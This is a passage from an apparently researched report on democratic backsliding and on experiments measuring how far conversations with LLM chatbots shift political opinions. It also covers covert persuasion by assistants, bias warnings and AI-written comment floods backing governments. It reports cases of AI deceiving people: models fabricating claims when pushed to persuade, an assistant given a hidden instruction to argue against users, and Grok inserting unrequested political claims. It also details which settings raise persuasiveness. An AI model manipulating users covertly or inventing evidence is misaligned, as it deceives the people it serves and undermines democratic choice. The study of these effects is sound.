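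Participants in the experiments were told as fact how competent a candidate was, but incumbents can influence what people believe about their performance. Bukele's government, for example, decides which deaths to count as homicides. This influence has limits, since a shopkeeper knows whether a gang still comes to collect money every week.

### Small steps and hidden intentions

A second explanation is that voters oppose authoritarian rule but don't recognise it in time. In the model in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025), a government carries out a reform that could make later abuses possible, and citizens then decide whether to keep it in office without knowing what it really wants.

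Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, explains an earlier version of the model. The incumbent is either a sincere conservative or a secret autocrat, and both would make the same changes in their first term. The challenger is a committed democrat whose policies voters like less. Voters always care more about democracy than about policy, so they would never knowingly re-elect an autocrat. They may still re-elect one by mistake, which is more likely the further apart the parties are and less likely the more voters suspect the incumbent.

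An incumbent's first move can decide whether he stays in office, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose voters think there is an 8% chance that a new prime minister is a secret autocrat rather than a sincere conservative, and that they would remove him if their estimate went above 10%. He then replaces some senior judges. If every sincere conservative would do the same, voters learn nothing about him and their estimate stays at 8%. But if every autocrat would do it and only half of sincere conservatives would, their estimate rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5), or about 15%, and he loses office. The incumbent therefore benefits from any believable story in which a sincere conservative would have done the same.

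When Poland's Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and began replacing judges, it could present this as unfinished business from the fall of communism. In the 1990s, the Constitutional Tribunal had struck down laws to vet judges for ties to the communist secret police. Nalepa argues that many of the party's voters sincerely believed this account and remained committed to the rule of law.

Experiments in Poland give the theory some support. Chiopris and colleagues report that their survey experiment clearly supports the model. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment around the 2019 election in which uncertainty about an incumbent's intentions made people with less experience of living in a democracy more likely to re-elect an incumbent who was making sweeping changes.

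However, people don't resolve this uncertainty impartially. In another Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, both government and opposition supporters thought the intentions were benign when their own party proposed changing checks and balances, and malicious when the other side did. Better information about an incumbent's intentions may therefore have little effect on the people whose votes he relies on.

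Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether the order of undemocratic steps matters. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about a governor who shared their party and their views on four issues. He took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to recall him. Three of the four groups read about undemocratic actions, which ranged from barring election officials from taking non-partisan donations to proposing to abolish a bipartisan election commission.

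When the governor began with the mildest act, 30% voted to remove him immediately, compared with 52% when he began with the most serious. By the end, 81% to 82% had voted to remove him at least once, regardless of the order. Starting with the mildest act only delayed some votes to remove him, but a real incumbent can use that delay to change the rules for removal, which Yeung did not let the governor do.

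The undemocratic acts account for about 21 percentage points of the 81%. In the fourth group, the governor did nothing undemocratic and merely annoyed people, for example by delaying the state budget, and 60% still voted to remove him at some point. Voting for a recall was evidently easy in this survey, since it did not hand the office to the other party and respondents counted as having removed the governor even if they changed their minds after his next action. The 81% is therefore not evidence that most partisans will defend democracy.

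Among the six cases, ambiguity best fits Hungary's first few years under Orbán. Parliament passed every change by lawful procedure, and most changes had some precedent in another democracy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that threats in a legal form also divide democracy's defenders, who often can't agree on whether there is a threat. But in 2014 Orbán announced that he was building an "illiberal state", which made his intentions clear at least to anyone who followed politics, and he won two more elections.

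The explanation doesn't fit Peru and El Salvador well. Fujimori used tanks openly, and Bukele jokingly called himself the world's coolest dictator in 2021. Their supporters saw what was happening and liked it, or liked them enough not to mind. But in South Korea and Senegal, the suddenness of the act probably did help the opposition. Everyone learned about it on the same day, which makes it easier for people to resist together. Israel's government had a similar problem in 2023 when it announced its changes to the courts all at once.

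### Does public opinion matter?

The political scientist Larry Bartels thinks explanations like these give voters too large a role. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), he used two decades of European surveys to argue that public attitudes had changed very little while commentators were describing a wave of populism. In his account, democracy broke down in Hungary and Poland because leaders who had won ordinary elections used their power to entrench themselves, which voters had not asked them to do. Hungarians in 2010 were punishing a failed government, and under Orbán many of them became more satisfied with the economy and even with how democracy was working.

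The cases support much of this account. None of the six electorates demanded the act before a leader proposed it, though Peru is a partial exception. In South Korea, conservatives followed their leaders, and their opposition to impeachment hardened once the party had decided to fight it. Brazil's outcome depended on a few judges, legislators and generals. In Peru in December 2022, President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve a Congress that was about as unpopular as the one Fujimori had closed. The army and police would not support him, and he was under arrest within hours, which shows that public contempt for Congress was not enough for such an attempt to succeed.

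The best reply to Bartels is that leaders, generals and legislators make their choices with the public in mind. Castillo was unpopular as well as isolated, and officers may find it easier to refuse a president whom few people would defend. South Korea offers the clearest evidence because so little time passed between the two votes to impeach Yoon. Nearly all of his party boycotted the first, on 7 December 2024, and it failed. A week later, with three quarters of the country in favour of impeachment and huge crowds outside the assembly, 12 members of his party voted to impeach him, which was enough. Yoon's defiant speech that week and officers' accounts of his orders to stop the legislators may also have swayed them. But members of his party had to face voters again, and several had received furious messages from them.

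Stable public opinion can also restrain leaders in ways that are hard to observe. Orbán spent years changing laws and buying up newspapers, which would have been pointless if voters couldn't hurt him. If an incumbent decides not to cancel an election because he expects an uproar, a survey of public attitudes won't record that decision. Bartels's evidence can show that Europeans did not become less democratic, but it can't show how leaders would have behaved if Europeans had cared less about democracy.

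His account also does not easily explain the end of the Orbán era, when voters removed a government that had arranged the courts, the media and the electoral system in its favour. They may not have done it to protect democracy. Prices, hospitals and corruption dominated the campaign, as a bad economy and a dishonest government had dominated the 2010 campaign. Many Hungarians probably voted for Magyar in 2026 for much the same reasons that they or their parents had once voted for Orbán.

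## How much a conversation with AI changes political opinions

If leaders hold back because they fear the public's reaction, an incumbent could benefit from softening that reaction in advance. Experiments now give fairly good estimates of how much one conversation with an LLM changes people's opinions. Talking for about ten minutes with a model that argues for a policy raises average agreement by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions of famous presidential candidates move much less, and most of the change disappears within months. These experiments mostly concerned ordinary policies and candidates, so they show how persuasive LLMs are in general, but not how well they could persuade people to tolerate a cancelled election.

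### The standard experiment

Researchers pay people recruited online to rate how much they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chats by text with an LLM instructed to argue for the statement. The control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with an LLM about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again.

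Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and afterwards the treatment group averages 57 and the control group 47. The treatment group moved by 12 points, but the effect is 10, the difference between the two groups. The control group is needed because people often give slightly different answers the second time, even when nobody has tried to persuade them.

Researchers usually report these effects in percentage points, but "scale points" is more accurate because they are changes in an average rating. A gain of 10 scale points could come from everybody moving by 10 points or from one person in five moving by 50, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

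### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. They covered 19 LLMs and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

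Across everything the researchers tried, the average effect was 9.4 scale points. Among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start, it was 15.2. They also measured how much each feature of the system added:

| Change to the system | Added effect (scale points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message written by AI | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
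| Persuasion training, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

For the persuasion training in the table, the researchers used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference.

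Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which was probably a much larger model, moved them by 10.5. A government that wanted a persuasive system would therefore not need the largest model. It might not need an AI company's cooperation either, since anyone can download and retrain an open-source model.

Giving models personal information added little to their persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a person's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some versions also their age, gender, ideology and party. None of the methods added more than 1 scale point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

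Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the *Science* study. The *Science* estimate deserves more weight because the study was large and found an advantage for conversation with two different models. But an LLM also presents far more material in a nine-minute conversation than in a 200-word message, so the advantage may not come only from answering people's objections.

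### Famous candidates and unfamiliar questions

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

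These effects are small, but campaigns seldom achieve larger ones. According to Waldron, the 3.9-point effect is roughly four times that of the advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the senior researchers on both studies, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than he would expect from campaign ads.

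Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people, and found much larger effects. Waldron reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in both countries. The study's supplementary tables contain almost the same figure for a slightly different comparison, between everyone who talked to a chatbot for one candidate and everyone who talked to a chatbot for the other:

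| Subject of the conversation | Gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, United States | 2.9 |
| Carney or Poilievre, Canada | 10.0 |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki, Poland | 9.9 |
| Legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, people without extreme views | 22.7 |

Each gap includes persuasion in both directions, so if the two opposing chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap. The Canadian gap of 10.0 would then correspond to an effect of about 5 in the *Science* experiments, which compared persuasion with no persuasion.

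The largest gap was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic substances, which was probably the question most voters had thought about least. About 500 people took part in the experiment, shortly before the vote. Even strong opponents became 14.8 points more favourable than a control group after talking to a chatbot that supported legalisation. Strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable when the chatbot argued against it.

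People are probably harder to persuade about someone they have heard about for years. A *Nature* referee noted in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that people often assume opinions of Trump are nearly fixed. The American results fit that assumption. Starting opinions, together with the version of the conversation people had, explained about 94% of the variation in their final opinions, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Mark Carney had entered electoral politics only in 2025, and Karol Nawrocki had never held elected office, so voters in those countries were still getting to know at least one candidate.

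The difference between a famous candidate and an unfamiliar question is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The figure of 22.7 leaves out people who began with extreme views, while the figures for the candidates include them. The experiments also took place in different countries at different times, and none of them assigned familiarity at random.

The pattern is still relevant to tolerance of undemocratic acts. Supporters' loyalty to an incumbent is probably firm, like Americans' opinions of Trump, but most people have no firm opinion about how many judges a court should have. A campaign might therefore increase support for a larger court fairly easily, at least before the parties take sides on it, without making people like the president any better.

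Persuasion on one question also carried over unevenly to others. Among people without extreme views, conversations about psychedelics produced a gap of 8.9 points in support for drug legalisation in general but had no detectable effect on views about cannabis. That may be because the chatbots weren't discussing cannabis, or because Massachusetts had legalised it years earlier and people had already made up their minds.

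The same peer review included a fair objection about the size of the American effect, that someone whose support for a candidate falls from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. Stated vote choices partly address this. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada, the differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre.

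Some of the American change came from encouraging existing supporters. Among Trump supporters who weren't already certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 4.0 scale points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among such Harris supporters, the rating was 5.2 points higher for those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. An incumbent whose supporters are uneasy about an undemocratic act could benefit from such encouragement even if it won over no opponents.

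### AI against expert human persuaders

In 2025 it was still unclear whether a skilled person could be more persuasive than an LLM. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, under conditions that favoured the humans. Human and AI persuaders held typed conversations with members of the British public and tried to raise their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

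| Human persuaders | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten statements themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement of about 1 point could have been due to chance. No individual persuader clearly beat the AI average.

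Speed explains much of the difference. A typical debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers forced the AI to write short messages at a debater's pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was therefore no better than these people at choosing what to put in a short message, but it could write much more in the same conversation.

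Among people who had opposed the statement they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The human conversations were typed exchanges between strangers. A party worker who has known a voter for years, or who can talk to them in person, might be more persuasive than any of these human groups.

The last experiment in the series measured donations to the charity Save the Children. People talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

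AI can evidently affect what people do with real money, though a pound is a small sum. Signing a petition is closer to political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real petitions, which people signed with their names and email addresses, and found sizable effects across two studies with 14,779 UK adults in total. But in summarising that work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to produce political action than to change opinions. A chatbot that makes people approve of a court bill won't necessarily get them to attend a rally for it or keep them away from a protest.

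### Why evidence works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed parts of an AI conversation one at a time to try to find out which part changes minds. They studied conspiracy theories, which people often keep believing after being corrected. Each participant described a theory they believed, explained why they believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the basic version, an LLM then argued against the theory with reasons and evidence that addressed what the person had written. Two experiments included 2,193 American adults.

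The conversations still reduced belief when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, or halved the length of its replies. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially. When participants explained why they had changed their minds, those who mentioned factual arguments tended to have changed more, but this was not true of those who mentioned rapport or storytelling.

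Some of the other changes may have had effects too small to detect. Each altered version in the first experiment had between 127 and 164 participants, and the researchers had planned the group sizes so that they could detect a halving of the persuasive effect. If announcing the intent to persuade had reduced that effect by a fifth, they could easily have missed the difference.

The election experiments also support the conclusion that chatbots are more persuasive when they use evidence. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 scale points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Dropping personalization in Poland had no detectable effect. In the *Science* study, models were more persuasive when told to rely on evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

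The studies differ somewhat on how much evidence people need. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message worked in place of a dialogue, and so did short replies. But in the contest with debaters, slowing and shortening the AI's messages removed about 4 points of its effect. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, so a short reply that answers them is enough. Someone weighing a tax or housing policy has no single claim to give up, and each extra argument may help a little. The groups in *Just the Facts* were also smaller, so a modest loss would have been harder to detect.

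If announcing the intent to persuade makes little difference, a law requiring campaigns to disclose that intent would give voters little protection. Suspicion of the source may protect them more. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of economists' consensus view on questions they had got wrong, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Voters may therefore resist a chatbot more if they learn that it is being used by the president's party than if they learn only that it is meant to change their minds.

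### Facts that need not be true

A model that persuades by supplying evidence can still persuade when some of that evidence is false. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an automated system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 scale points, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

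Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones. The evidence fits this, since false claims don't seem to persuade people more than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. People felt they had learned something just as often from false claims as from true ones. A campaign that argued from invented facts would therefore lose little unless someone else exposed the falsehoods.

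In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told both to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, take this to mean that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models have learned. A model defending an undemocratic act might face a related difficulty, because there may be little good evidence for an honest case. That should limit how persuasive it can be, but a model that makes up plausible claims instead might persuade people nearly as well.

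### How long the effects last

About a month after one of the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences lasted more than a month. Their estimate is less secure than it sounds because it compares how much each person changed at first with how much of that change remained later. When the researchers directly compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, the remaining gap was about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who came back.

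In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, researchers again asked 2,782 participants from the contest with experts for their opinions. Most had held their conversation about ten months earlier, and the rest about five months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had taken part received another £1, and those who had talked to the AI did not give significantly more than the comparison group.

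It is unusual for one conversation to still have an effect of 1.9 points after most of a year, and this suggests that participants had not merely been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But these were opinions about ordinary policies. Opinions about democratic rules might revert faster, since Voelkel and colleagues' treatments lost most of their effect on such opinions within about two weeks. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these follow-ups didn't test that.

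Because the effect fades this quickly, it is more useful for undemocratic acts that need public support only briefly. An incumbent who puts a court-packing plan to a referendum needs support on a single day and could concentrate the conversations in the week before the vote. An incumbent who postpones an election by a year needs people to tolerate the delay all year, and someone a chatbot persuaded at the start might keep about a seventh of the change in opinion by the end.

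## Whether persuasive AI reaches people in ordinary life

Persuasive conversations with AI seem to be rare outside experiments. The researchers who found large effects mostly paid people to discuss a political question with a chatbot, and a campaign has to find another way to start that conversation. A campaign's effect on average opinion is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. A chatbot that moves people by 10 scale points but talks to one adult in a hundred would move the national average by 0.1 points.

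In the most realistic test so far, an AI assistant that people used every week argued against their views for eight weeks, but those views barely changed. People have also used AI to fill social media and radio with praise for several governments. This praise can reach people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. The companies and researchers who exposed these campaigns did not measure whether the praise changed anyone's opinion.

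### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. They began with the second step, in two experiments with about 10,000 Americans. A chat with Claude and a video of a teacher making the same case each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbot also did no better than real campaign advertisements on three issues.

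Other experiments have found stronger results for AI than this one. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about that many in a single message.

For the first step, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The ads cost $200 and led to 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. The researchers then offered people $1 to take part, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay.

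| How the campaign reaches people | Cost of each contact | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the YouTube advertisement only because Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of the advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would put the advertisement at about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. They applied no such discount to the chatbot, although they found that people who came from Meta engaged with it less than paid participants did. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that people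 may be more sceptical of AI outside scientific studies.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 typed at least two messages to the chatbot, or about 9 in every 1,000. If a campaign could show the advertisement to 130 million American adults and get the same response, it would have an estimated 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Persuading this many people could decide a very close election, but it would hardly change the public's overall reaction if an election were cancelled.

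### Eight weeks with an assistant that takes sides

An incumbent would not need to recruit anyone if a popular assistant already favoured the government. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but an owner could try to steer people more subtly.

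*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested subtle persuasion by an AI assistant. The researchers built an assistant that could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The first group, of 1,422 users, got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot during the final survey.

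Under the hidden instruction, the assistant could bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then only once, in a sentence or two.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

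| Movement towards the position the AI argued for | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score from three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Average answer on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The change of 0.034 standard deviations was just large enough to be statistically significant. In seven weekly surveys along the way, the researchers detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

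The covert approach persuaded people less than the open one only partly because its argument reached fewer of them. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the group's average should have moved by about half that, or 0.18. It moved by less than a fifth of 0.18. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among the people the argument reached. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark gives people much less to think about than a sustained argument.

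Timing may also explain some of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unclear how much of the 21-point change would have lasted.

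People with the restrained covert assistant were also slightly more likely than those with the ordinary one to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and people didn't measurably use the covert assistant less during the eight weeks. An owner who pushed harder would probably lose more users.

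### How far the result carries over to undemocratic acts

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they thought opinions about it would be easy to change. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and the topic fits into everyday conversations about work and money. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on their platform and immigration in 0.3%. They would expect even smaller effects on a question that already divides the parties.

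The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled. Those who did knew they might encounter persuasive information, and they earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The payments probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train its model to be more persuasive.

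The experiment also took place in a country where people could check what they heard and switch to another assistant. In a country where state television repeated the assistant's argument and the government blocked competing assistants, people would hear the same argument from several sources and have no other assistant to switch to. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect a covert campaign by regularly asking the assistant the same questions and comparing the answers. That safeguard depends on someone being free to publish the results. The commercial penalty for an assistant loyal to the government would be much weaker in such a country, though this doesn't show that the assistant would be persuasive there.

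A crisis could also create more opportunities for AI to persuade people. Politics is normally a small part of what people discuss with AI. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. But if a president postponed an election, many people would probably ask their assistant whether he was allowed to, so the assistant would not have to raise the subject itself.

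Part of the same project gives some idea of what might follow. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and randomly assigned some of them a version that presented it favourably. Those users became 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. That is about five times the covert effect on basic income, but less than half the effect of the open conversation. In a real crisis, users would also hear from judges, neighbours and the opposition.

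### Warnings about the chatbot

Short warnings about political bias can make a chatbot noticeably less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an experiment on economic misconceptions with 2,144 Americans. Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants read that its training data favoured sources sympathetic to the other party. The strongest version of the warning also showed a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

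The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Without any warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. People who saw it stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

An incumbent's own supporters might not react this way. The warning said the chatbot was biased against the reader's party, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test how people respond to one biased towards their own. Supporters who are uneasy about a postponed election might even find such a chatbot reassuring.

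Incumbents could also use these warnings. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful in this experiment, so the warning weakened an accurate correction. A president who convinced his supporters that independent chatbots favour the opposition could make it harder for those chatbots to correct a false claim about election fraud.

A more neutral warning worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The participants, 3,208 Americans across two experiments, then discussed housing policy or another political question with a model trying to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. It had no significant effect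 on their general trust in AI. Telling people which position the model would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

This seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that an AI could still talk people out of conspiracy theories after announcing that it would try. One possible reason is that Orchinik and Rand also warned people that the model might leave things out, which gives them a reason to doubt its evidence. The topics also differed. Most political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a person who suspects the model is being selective can assume that it left out the better ones.

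In both sets of experiments, people saw the warning just before the conversation. A warning from a school lesson or a news report would still have to work weeks or months later. A government that wanted its assistant to persuade people would have no reason to show the warning on screen.

### Accounts that imitate a majority

A campaign can post comments under news stories to reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation. Several operations have used AI to post such comments in support of incumbents.

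In the Philippines, someone used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments, mostly of ten words or fewer, praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticising his vice-president, Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos from five channels that the operation also ran, and other accounts posted them on Facebook under stories from mainstream news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) linked the activity to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Metro Manila. The company had not answered questions when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*. Every comment OpenAI found had fewer than ten likes, shares or replies, and most had none.

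A network in Rwanda was larger. According to OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), people there used ChatGPT to write thousands of posts for the ruling party before the 2024 election, and these attracted just as little engagement. OpenAI's first lead came from researchers at Clemson University, who had described the network in *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024). One of them wrote in Polity's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024) that at least 464 accounts had flooded discussion of a journalists' investigation into the suspicious death of a reporter who had criticised Paul Kagame's government. The network produced more than 650,000 messages in about half a year.

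The Rwandan flooding is unusually relevant to tolerance because it drowned out discussion of a possible attack on press freedom. Something similar happened in Kenya after protests against the government's 2024 finance bill. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) found a suspicious network of accounts that seemed to coordinate in boosting hashtags, as pro-government and anti-protest messages began to compete with the protesters' own.

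Few likes would be a clear sign that a campaign's individual comments are failing to persuade people, but the campaign may still make a government look popular. Suppose 1,000 real people each comment once on a postponed election, with 900 objecting to the delay and 100 supporting it. If 50 fake accounts each add 40 comments in favour, 70% of all the comments now support the delay, even if nobody likes any of the fake ones. People who object may then conclude that they are in the minority.

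There is little evidence that flooding social media with posts makes a view seem more popular than it is in real campaigns. OpenAI found that the Philippine operation aimed to flood Facebook's comment sections, and judged it partly successful at best. In Rwanda, the hashtags that the network promoted were sometimes among the ten most popular on X, though other accounts used them too. Platforms may also rank comments without likes so low that few people see them. To find out whether flooding misleads readers about majority opinion, researchers would need to ask them what they think most people believe, and the published accounts of these operations include no such survey.

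AI makes flooding cheaper and more varied, but it can still be detected. Some Rwandan accounts posted hundreds of times an hour, and several posted identical text. OpenAI also points out that thousands of AI-written posts on one theme start to resemble each other, because there are only so many ways to make the same short point. But exposure doesn't always end an operation. Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* describes an account that used AI-generated images to attack South Africa's president after the Clemson researchers had identified it in June 2024.

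### Commercial campaigns and state media

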